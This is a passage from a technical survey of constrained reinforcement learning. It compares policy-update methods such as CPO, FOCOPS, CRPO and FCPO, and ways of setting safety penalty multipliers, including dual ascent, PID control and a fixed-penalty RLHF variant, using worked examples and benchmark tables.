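Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as having guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The amount by which a policy can exceed the cost limit has an upper bound that tends to zero as the steps shrink, but this doesn't guarantee that the excess is small at the settings people use. The bound also applies only when the update is solved exactly, whereas the practical algorithm uses samples and approximations. The same paper gives a stricter update that adds to the predicted cost a penalty for moving away from the current policy. From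 a safe start, this update would keep every policy within the cost limit, but at discount factors near 1 its steps might be too small to be useful.

CPO did far better in simulation than the worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle, and trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A method that learned its multiplier during training usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it along the way. On one task, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. In most of these tests, CPO's cost included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which gave it some extra protection.

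### FOCOPS

CPO looks for the best next policy among those that the network can represent. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), first drop that restriction. Among all policies in the trust region, the best one that fits the budget has a formula:

$$\pi_{\text{next}}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

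This policy raises the probability of actions that bring more reward than average and lowers the probability of those that bring more cost. The temperature τ controls how far the policy moves, and ν is again a multiplier on cost. Zhang and colleagues write this policy as π*, but it is only the best next step and may be far from the CMDP's optimal policy.

A network usually cannot reproduce the formula exactly, so FOCOPS then trains the network to match it as closely as possible in KL divergence. This projection onto the policy class needs only ordinary gradients, so FOCOPS does not have to approximate H or its inverse.

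The derivation assumes that the current policy is within budget, and in theory τ and ν come from solving a dual problem at each update. Solving it takes too much computation for large tasks, so the practical algorithm keeps τ fixed and raises or lowers ν according to whether the last policy exceeded the budget. The practical algorithm is therefore partly a learned-multiplier method. A poor value of ν can lead to an unsafe update even though the formula is exact. In the two-action example at p = 0.2 and τ = 1.5, the formula gives p = 0.33 with ν = 0, which is over budget, and p = 0.26 with ν = 0.5. With ν = 1, the policy does not change.

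Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots with a speed limit of half the speed of an unconstrained robot. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six, for example 4,530 against 3,953 on the humanoid. Its average cost exceeded the limit on two robots, by 0.2% and 3%. One of these, the swimmer, started training above the limit, although the theory requires training to start within it. The rising multiplier then brought the swimmer's cost down close to the limit.

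### CRPO

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, do without a multiplier altogether. CRPO stands for constraint-rectified policy optimization, and each round of it has three steps:

1. Estimate the reward and cost of the current policy.
2. If the estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, save the policy and take a step that increases reward.
3. Otherwise, take a step that reduces cost and ignore reward.

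If there are several budgets, the third step can pick any budget that the policy exceeds. At the end, CRPO returns one of the saved policies at random. In the two-action example with η = 0.02, CRPO raises p until it passes 0.32, and then p moves back and forth across that value.

This crude rule comes with a stronger theorem than CPO has. For a problem with S states and A actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most on the order of

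$$\frac{\sqrt{SA}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

The shortfall is relative to the optimal policy of the whole CMDP, and the starting policy can be safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, so it can represent any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. It also assumes natural gradient steps, which use H⁻¹ as CPO does, and accurate estimates of every action's value in every state. The tolerance has to shrink in line with the bound.

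The proof for CRPO tracks the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one. CRPO takes a cost step only when the current policy's expected cost exceeds d + η. The optimal policy's expected cost is at most d, so each cost step also moves the current policy towards the optimal one, reducing the divergence by roughly η times the step size. Since the divergence starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, the run cannot consist entirely of cost steps. Reward steps reduce the divergence in proportion to the gap in expected reward between the optimal policy and the current one, so the average reward of the saved policies cannot be far below the optimal policy's either.

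The proof holds whatever the optimal policy is, and CRPO never uses that policy. The proof also does not need a strictly safe policy, because the tolerance η provides the margin. In return, however, CRPO's final policy may exceed the budget by about η.

Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in a problem with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99 would take 400 million rounds, where the largest possible return is 100. The number of estimation steps in each round also grows about as fast as T, so halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many estimation steps overall.

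A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network. It adds an error that falls as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving this error takes a network 256 times wider. The theorem also assumes that the true values of every policy lie in a class of functions that very wide networks can represent, that the states the agent visits are well spread out, and that the noise in the agent's estimates is rarely extreme. The noise condition only improves the theorem's dependence on the probability of failure. The assumption about values matters more because an engineer has no practical way to check it for every policy.

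The paper's own tests of CRPO used two small tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm. CRPO got its costs below the limits much faster than a method with a learned multiplier, and the results changed little across tolerance settings. In a large network, however, a step that reduces cost might undo much of what earlier reward steps achieved.

### Updates that work from an unsafe policy

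CPO needs a separate recovery rule because its update may have no solution. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (FCPO; Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes this need by turning the budget constraint into a penalty. Its update maximises predicted reward minus σ times the predicted excess over the budget, and the penalty is zero for policies predicted to stay within the budget. The update can then choose any policy in the trust region, including unsafe ones, so it always has a solution.

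This kind of penalty needs less precise tuning than a multiplier. In the two-action example, the penalised score is p − σ·max(0, p − 0.3), which is highest at p = 0.3 for every σ above 1. The Lagrangian with a multiplier of 2 would instead lead the agent never to play A. Setting σ too high does no harm here, at least when the optimisation is exact, but with σ below 1 the agent would always play A.

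The proof therefore assumes that σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier of the update problem. This assumption depends on an optimum, but only that of the next step, and an upper bound on the multiplier is enough. Sun and colleagues tried σ values of 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the results barely changed. This fits the theory but doesn't show what happens below 5, where the condition might fail.

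*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption. The method is for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the best action can depend on how much time is left. It is based on a version of the advantage identity with a separate term for each step. They observe that training often becomes volatile near the limit, because a penalty that starts only at the limit changes the agent's behaviour abruptly. e-COP therefore adds a quadratic damping term that starts earlier. With a multiplier of 2 and a damping coefficient of 10, for example, it starts 0.2 below the limit. Damping is proven to leave the solution unchanged only when the coefficient exceeds an unknown threshold, but too large a coefficient hurts performance, so e-COP adjusts the coefficient during training.

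Other recent methods change the step itself. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks that allow no cost at all, and mixes the reward and cost directions so that each step achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible cost reduction. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) brings the agent back within budget gradually. It computes a policy that is somewhat closer to the safe set, trains the network to copy it, and repeats. This suits the early stages of training, when the agent does not yet know where the limits are. The theory guarantees convergence to the safe set, but not to the best policy in it.

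RL-SGF, the method from *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is the most conservative about safety. CPO approximates cost by a straight line, which can underestimate it. RL-SGF adds a quadratic term that prevents this if its step size h is small enough. With exact estimates, a safe policy then always leads to another safe policy, and each step uses at most a fraction αh of the unused budget, where α is a setting. If αh is a half, an agent in the two-action example that starts at p = 0.2 can reach at most 0.25 after one step, 0.275 after two, and so on towards 0.3.

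The next policy is safe with high probability if the estimates are based on enough episodes. The number needed grows with the inverse square of a margin that depends on the unused budget and the length of the step, so it can become very large close to the limit. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so the agent's estimates of what is safe get worse and may eventually make the policy less safe.

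### What the comparisons found

The first large comparison did not favour CPO. It appeared in a 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam (CPO's lead author) and Amodei that introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a learned multiplier earned more reward than CPO in that comparison, and they saw the same on several of their own speed-limit tasks. But although TRPO with a learned multiplier earned more than CPO on five of their six robots, its average cost was over the limit on three of those five, by nearly 9% in one case, while CPO stayed within the limit on all six. Exceeding the limit does not explain the whole difference, since another multiplier method earned nearly twice as much as CPO on the walking robot while staying within it.

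Sun and colleagues ran a newer comparison on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps and then tested it with ten new random seeds. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0 (15.0) | 64.2 (84.1) | 96.2 (13.7) |
| CarCircle | 37.3 (64.7) | 37.9 (92.1) | 38.7 (16.1) |
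| PointGoal | 20.0 (26.5) | 16.7 (29.3) | 21.3 (29.8) |
| CarGoal | 22.5 (30.3) | 19.8 (30.8) | 24.0 (31.4) |
| SafetyAnt | 3,031 (14.3) | 3,035 (13.9) | 3,336 (17.1) |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 1,844 (21.0) | 2,875 (0.5) | 3,053 (5.1) |
| SafetySwimmer | 39.5 (26.7) | 44.6 (25.2) | 147.4 (19.4) |
| SafetyHumanoid | 6,388 (0.2) | 5,934 (20.4) | 6,620 (5.9) |

FCPO received the highest reward on every task and stayed within the cost limit on six, compared with four for CPO and three for FOCOPS. On the two Goal tasks, which have randomly placed obstacles, all three methods exceeded the limit, and FCPO had the highest cost.

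CPO's result for CarCircle matches another baseline's in the same table to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. Sun and colleagues also tested the policies without randomness, which matters because the optimal policy of a CMDP is often random. If the optimal policy in the two-action example always took its more likely action, it would play only B and earn nothing, while an unsafe policy with p = 0.6 would play only A. They therefore tested a somewhat different policy from the one whose cost they limited in training. On PointCircle, FCPO's reward was about 47 during training and 96 in the test.

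*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured safety during training instead. A simulated robot had to get past five obstacles to reach a target. The table gives the average return over the last 100 updates (closer to zero is better) and the share of all policies during training whose estimated cost was within budget.

| Method | Robot that moves in any direction | Robot that has to steer |
|---|---|---|
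| Learned multiplier, starting at 0 | −53.0 (26.7% safe) | −60.5 (2.2% safe) |
| Learned multiplier, starting at 4 | −55.5 (85.4% safe) | −60.7 (83.3% safe) |
| CPO | −41.3 (99.88% safe) | −61.5 (99.72% safe) |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 (99.96% safe) | −48.0 (99.83% safe) |

CPO and RL-SGF were almost equally safe, and RL-SGF earned clearly more reward only with the robot that has to steer. The CPO version tested replaced the matrix H with the identity, so its trust region limited changes in parameters rather than in behaviour. A full version might have done better. For the first robot, RL-SGF used 100 episodes per update, or 150,000 in total, although even with 10 per update, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe. The researchers also built a safe starting policy for that robot by hand, with actions that pointed away from the obstacles.

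Mattick and colleagues compared SafeMPO with highly tuned baselines in difficult constrained environments. They report that even the simplest algorithm from their theory performed as well as the baselines or better.

All of these tests are in simulation, where fresh data is easy to collect. Apart from SafeMPO's, the updates described here need new data from each new policy, because the surrogate is accurate only near the policy that produced the data. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes such methods as data-inefficient but useful for their clear theory and as strong baselines. A physical robot would need more than three months of continuous running to complete 150,000 one-minute episodes.

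### Does local improvement reach the global optimum?

If the policy class contains every policy, a budget does not by itself create suboptimal local optima. Suppose a policy is within budget but not optimal. Mixing its occupancy measure with a little of the optimal policy's gives the occupancy measure of an actual policy, as in the proof of strong duality. This new policy stays within budget and earns slightly more reward. A safe direction of improvement therefore always exists, even though the optimal policy that defines it is unknown.

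A small change in occupancy can still require a large change in the policy. Suppose that in the original two-junction example, where turning right twice earns 1, the agent always turns left at both junctions. The mixture turns right occasionally at the first junction and always at the second. A small change at either junction alone earns nothing, so the gradient is zero and following it leaves the policy unchanged. The agent also never reaches the second junction, so it has no data from there. This is why CRPO's theorem requires accurate values for every state and action, including those that the current policy almost never tries. Given those values, a natural gradient step would teach the agent to turn right at the second junction, however rarely it got there.

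A limited policy class can leave a method stuck at a suboptimal policy, even with more data. For example, a robot may have two routes around an obstacle, a slower one on the left and a faster one on the right. Its policy outputs a single steering angle with a little random noise. Changing this policy from the left route to the right in small steps would produce intermediate policies that steer into the obstacle. A method that keeps every policy within the constraint therefore stays with the slower route. A policy that chose the left route 95% of the time and the right route 5% of the time would be safe and slightly better, but this class does not contain it.

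Guarantees are weaker for general policy classes. The problem is non-convex and, as *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. RL-SGF is guaranteed to get close to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where, to first order, no small change improves reward without breaking the budget. The slower of two routes around an obstacle can be such a point. CPO's theorems limit the harm from a single update but do not establish where a series of updates ends. An engineer can train from several starting policies and keep the best safe result, but this does not show how far that result is from the optimum.

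## How is the right penalty for unsafe behaviour found when it is not known?

Engineers have to find the right weight if they train on the reward minus a weighted penalty for unsafe behaviour, instead of solving a new subproblem at every update as CPO does. Duality theory gives an upper limit on the weight, and a training program can adjust the weight automatically, but in some problems no fixed weight singles out the optimal policy.

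### Why the optimal multiplier is not enough

In the two-action example, every policy scores the same at the optimal multiplier, which is 1. An engineer who tried every multiplier in turn would see the agent switch at 1 from always playing A to always playing B, and would never find the policy that plays A 30% of the time.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a less artificial case. A robot monitors two regions on either side of a central area. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. A robot that picks at random between its two available moves spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is optimal.

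Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in the centre and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it does best by returning to the centre every other step, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, it does best by staying in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, the robot earns the same whatever it does.

Every optimal policy of a constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. But because the Lagrangian is an unconstrained objective, it always has a maximiser that never randomises. So whenever the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, at least two policies tie, and maximising the Lagrangian does not determine which one solves the constrained problem.

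A KL penalty breaks the tie. With a reference policy that plays A and B equally often, the best policy in the two-action example is p = 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/β)). For β = 0.1, p is exactly 0.3 when the multiplier λ is about 1.08. But p is still sensitive to the multiplier, falling from 0.5 at λ = 1 to 0.12 at λ = 1.2.

### Adjusting the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent switch between policies for as long as it runs. They call it state augmentation, because the multiplier becomes part of the state that the policy observes:

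1. Train one policy on many different multipliers, with the multiplier as an extra input, so that it learns the best behaviour for each.
2. After training, set the multiplier to 0 and run the policy for a short period.
3. Raise the multiplier if the agent missed its requirement in that period, lower it if the agent did better than required, and repeat.

In the two-action example with a step size of 0.1, each play of A raises the multiplier by 0.07 and each play of B lowers it by 0.03. The agent plays A 15 times in a row, which takes the multiplier past 1, and then plays A three times in ten on average. Because the multiplier tracks the total excess cost, that total never exceeds 10.7, or about 0.01 per play over 1,000 plays.

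Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, but the algorithm never uses one. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

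The drawback is that training does not produce a single safe policy. The agent has to keep measuring its costs after deployment, and it may behave unsafely for a while, as with the 15 plays of A. The method suits a monitoring robot better than a language model, because few systems score the harm of every response a released model writes.

Another kind of state augmentation records how much of the budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method, Sauté RL, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. The method aims to keep every episode within budget, which is stricter than limiting the average cost. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), the method had an average cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost. A method with an automatically adjusted multiplier had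 an average cost of 13.7, and its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more. Its reward was only slightly higher, at 2.91 compared with 2.81 for Sauté RL.

### How large can the optimal multiplier be?

An upper bound on the optimal multiplier is useful even where the multiplier does not settle the policy. The bound given earlier is the reward that a strictly safe policy gives up, divided by its margin below the budget, so it depends on which strictly safe policy is used. In the two-action example, playing only B gives a bound of 1, which is the exact value of the multiplier. If we add an action C with reward 0.25 and cost 0.1, the optimal policy mixes A and C and earns about 0.42, and the optimal multiplier is 0.83. The bound from B rises to 1.39, while the bound from C equals the optimal multiplier. An engineer who already has a good strictly safe policy can therefore get a tighter bound.

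The cruder version of the bound replaces the unknown optimal reward with the largest possible one. For γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a margin of 5, it gives 100/5 = 20. These numbers apply only to their own task. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the optimal multiplier by the same constant. For the same reason, when language-model training normalises rewards within a group of responses, as some does, it changes how heavily a given multiplier weighs the penalty against the reward.

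Some proofs use the bound to cap the multiplier. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) assume that a strictly safe policy exists and restrict the multiplier to values between 0 and λ_max. Their limit on the number of updates can grow with the seventh power of λ_max, so doubling the cap could make the limit 128 times as large. Their published algorithm has no cap and only keeps the multiplier from going below 0, so it does not need the bound as an input.

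### Charging only for the excess

An upper bound is more directly useful with a one-sided penalty like FCPO's, which charges only for expected cost above the budget. For the whole problem, not just one update, the penalised score is

$$J_r(\pi)-w\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

In the two-action example with w = 0.8, always playing A scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which beats the optimal policy's 0.3. With w = 2, always playing A scores −0.4, and the best choice is p = 0.3.

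The penalty weight w must exceed the optimal multiplier λ*. By strong duality, a policy that exceeds the budget by x earns at most J_r(π*) + λ*x, so it scores at most J_r(π*) − (w − λ*)x after the penalty. If w is above λ*, every unsafe policy therefore scores less than the optimal policy π*. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states a version of this result for policy updates, with a weight at least as large as the largest multiplier. But if w only equals λ*, an unsafe policy can score as well as π*. In the example, every p from 0.3 to 1 scores 0.3 when w = 1.

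The penalty works because it starts abruptly at the budget. A squared penalty of (w/2)(p − 0.3)² is almost flat just above the budget, so the agent settles at p = 0.3 + 1/w, which exceeds the budget for every finite weight w. A logarithmic barrier, μ log(0.3 − p), keeps the agent at p = 0.3 − μ, which is safe but earns less than the optimum. The barrier also needs a safe policy to start from.

In theory, any sufficiently large penalty weight works, so engineers tend to choose a large one. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used a weight of 5 throughout and found it effective across different tasks, although estimating the largest multiplier was intractable.

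With gradient training, however, a very large weight reduces the agent's reward. Suppose an agent in the two-action example adjusts p with a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 20. Below the budget, each step raises p by 0.01. Above it, the slope is 1 − 20 = −19, so each step lowers p by 0.19. The agent cycles between 0.12 and 0.31 and earns 0.215 on average, more than a quarter below the optimal reward. With a weight of 2, it would stay within 0.01 of the budget.

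### Certifiable Safe RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fine-tune language models with a one-sided penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward that a second model learned from human judgements. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added a cost model that scores how harmful a response is, and adjusted the multiplier on that cost during training. Pandit and colleagues instead use a fixed weight and penalise the model only when the average cost of a batch of responses is over the threshold.

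They assume that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and prove that if w is at least R_max/ε, the policy with the highest penalised score exceeds the budget by at most ε and obtains at least as much reward as the optimal policy. For the first part, they note that a policy that exceeds the budget by more than ε scores less than R_max − wε, which is at most 0. The optimal policy incurs no penalty and, according to the proof, scores at least 0, so the unsafe policy cannot have the highest score.

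But the theorem's assumptions allow the optimal policy's reward to be negative. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns −1, so R_max is 1. For ε = 0.6, the formula gives a weight of 1.67. Always playing A then scores −0.17, while the optimal policy scores −0.4. The agent would therefore always play A and exceed the budget by 0.7, more than the theorem allows. A weight of 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

With this correction, the theorem needs neither the optimal multiplier nor a strictly safe policy, because the tolerance ε replaces the margin. If some policy stays more than ε below the budget, the corrected weight is also larger than the optimal multiplier, and the excess is zero. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty that Pandit and colleagues add in training. Including it would raise the required weight by an amount that depends on the unknown distance between the optimal policy and the reference policy.

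Pandit and colleagues did not use the formula in their experiments. They chose a weight of 20 by trying several values, and they say their algorithm uses no information about R_max. Their settings clip scores at 50. If rewards could be that large, the original formula would guarantee only that a weight of 20 keeps the excess to at most 2.5, while the cost model's scores never go above 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require a weight of 1,000, or 2,000 with the correction.

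The list of settings gives budget thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost scores lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally, these thresholds would put every policy over budget, and the one-sided penalty would act as an ordinary fixed multiplier. The minus sign may be a convention in the code, since elsewhere Pandit and colleagues treat scores below 0.5 as safe.

Pandit and colleagues also trained a new cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons between responses, so it can give a harmless response a high cost because another response was even safer. On 1,000 labelled responses, it flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The new model, which learns from labels of "safe" and "unsafe", flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. The researchers trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty to separate the effects of the two.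 Human evaluators then judged the policies' responses to prompts from the researchers' own collection and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content.

| Cost model | Training objective | Own prompts: safe | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
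| New | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The penalty helped with both cost models, but on JailbreakBench it helped more with the new one, adding 20.5 percentage points compared with 10.5 for the old one. A penalty on excess cost can't do much if the cost model flags most harmless text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of making the penalty one-sided, because a learned multiplier may have settled well below 20, and a fixed multiplier of 20 might have worked just as well.

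In other tests, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe with weights between 3 and 10. With a weight of 30, all responses were in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. In exact optimisation, every weight above the optimal multiplier would give the same policy, so this loss of helpfulness probably comes from the training process, or from a budget that the model could never meet. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task. In their method, people find the weight by trial and error, instead of the program learning a multiplier.

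They also apply the penalty to individual responses. The model writes ten, and the program returns the one with the highest penalised score. An expert judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. Penalising each response is stricter than penalising the average. In the two-action example, a single play of A exceeds the budget by 0.7, so a weight of 2 would rule out A entirely.

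### Learning the multiplier by dual ascent

The usual alternative to trial and error is to adjust the multiplier during training. After each policy update, the program measures the cost and sets

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

This method, often called dual ascent, raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under. An engineer has to supply the budget d, the starting multiplier and the step size η. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a library of safe learning algorithms, gives an example with a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Setting these values does not require knowing the optimal policy, but they are hard to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that large values for the starting multiplier and step size may lead to low reward,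 and small ones to violations.

If the optimal multiplier is unknown and the starting value is too low, some violation is unavoidable, because the multiplier rises only when the agent exceeds the budget. Under the plain rule above, a multiplier that starts at 0 can reach 1 only after the agent has exceeded the budget by a total of at least 1/η, or about 29 units of cost when η = 0.035. This helps explain why, in the earlier tests with obstacles, starting the multiplier at 4 was much safer than starting it at 0.

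### Why the multiplier circles

Dual ascent may not settle down even when it starts close to the right answer. In the two-action example, let the agent and the multiplier take gradient steps of the same size α. Write u = p − 0.3 and v = λ − 1 for their distances from the solution. Each step changes u to u − αv and v to v + αu. The squared distance from the solution is then

$$(u-\alpha v)^2+(v+\alpha u)^2=(1+\alpha^2)(u^2+v^2),$$

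which is larger than before. For α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step. An agent that starts at p = 0.4 with λ = 1 goes round the solution once in about 63 steps and ends up 37% further away. After about 220 steps, p swings between 0 and 0.6. A smaller step size slows the spiral but never reverses it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this for bilinear problems in general, where the objective is a product of the two sets of variables. If σ measures how strongly two variables affect each other, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²). In the two-action example, σ is 1.

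The underlying problem is that the multiplier adjusts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget. By then it is too high, and the agent becomes too cautious. The delay is longer when the policy is slow to respond. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a method of this kind on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, but the robot did not change its behaviour until about 390,000.

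### Averaging

The average of all policies produced during training can still come close to meeting the safety budget. Summing the multiplier updates shows that, after K updates, the average excess over the budget is at most λ_K/(ηK), where λ_K is the multiplier and η is its step size. This bound tends to zero as K grows if the multiplier stays bounded, which proofs usually derive from the existence of a policy that stays strictly below the budget.

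The agent uses the average by picking one of the stored policies at random at the start of each episode. This reproduces the average of their occupancy measures, but some episodes will run a policy that is well over budget. Storing thousands of copies of a large network is also impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not give the same result. If one network steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the averaged network may steer straight into it. Engineers normally deploy the last iterate, so they need the iterates to stop circling.

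### PID control

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like the one in a thermostat. Dual ascent reacts only to the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control. They add a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative term, which reacts when cost is rising. With Δ for the current excess, I for its running total (never below 0) and ∂ for any rise in cost since the last update, the multiplier is

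$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

The proportional term removes most of the delay. In the two-action example with α = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step without this term. Adding p − 0.3 to the multiplier at each step makes the distance shrink by about 4.6% per step on average, so it halves roughly every 15 steps. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit.

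Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control damped the oscillations and reduced violations over a wide range of K_I settings on simulated robots in Safety Gym. Without proportional control, a very large K_I also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots received less reward. The researchers also rescaled the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient to make the settings less dependent on the task. Training was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

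PID control replaces one step size with three gains, and later researchers had mixed results with it. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain learned multiplier, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative gain on two driving tasks. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121 on one task, while lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduced the cost from 114 to 68 on the other. When several budgets apply at once, the multipliers also affect one another through the policy, and *LOCU* (2026) found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of gains.

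### Regularisation and quadratic corrections

Regularisation changes the problem so that the spiral turns inwards. In their work on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term τλ²/2 that pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. In the bilinear example with quadratic regularisers of size τ on both variables, each step multiplies the distance by √((1 − ατ)² + α²σ²). For α = τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance halves about every 140 steps. Without the regularisers, it would double in about the same number of steps.

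However, penalising large multipliers shifts the solution, letting the agent exceed the budget by τ times the multiplier. In the two-action example, p settles at about 0.40 for τ = 0.1 and at 0.31 for τ = 0.01. A smaller τ requires smaller steps. An engineer can compensate by training on a tighter budget, but choosing how much tighter requires an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, and some policy must be able to meet the tighter budget.

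A KL penalty in language-model training regularises only the policy. Li, Ju and Shroff note that the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier, so the standard guarantee for the last iterate does not apply. They instead use an optimistic method, which corrects each update using the predicted next gradient.

CSPO adds a quadratic penalty only when the cost exceeds the budget, so the solution does not move. The penalty acts like a temporary increase in the multiplier, larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and smaller where it responds strongly, to avoid overshooting. On the PointGoal navigation task, with a budget of 25, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for a plain learned multiplier. PID control did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where it earned 2,798 and CSPO earned 2,008 within the same budget. Belouadah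 and colleagues propose a rule that sets the correction strength automatically, but they used different strengths for the navigation and running tasks.

A quadratic penalty can also help when each state has its own limit, and so its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that using a network to learn these multipliers worsens the oscillations, partly because the network may extend a hazard's large multiplier to safe states nearby.

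### How close do learned multipliers get?

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared learned multipliers with the best fixed one they could find. For each of eight tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and chose the most suitable multiplier for each budget. The best multiplier varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the average return on the four navigation tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

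| Task and budget | Best fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointGoal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointButton, 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| PointPush, 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| PointCircle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
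| PointButton, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| PointPush, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither dual ascent nor PID control is consistently better. With a budget of 10, dual ascent stayed within the budget on all four tasks and PID control on only one. With a budget of 25, PID control stayed within it on three tasks and dual ascent on one, although two of the runs that exceeded the budget did so by about 2% or less.

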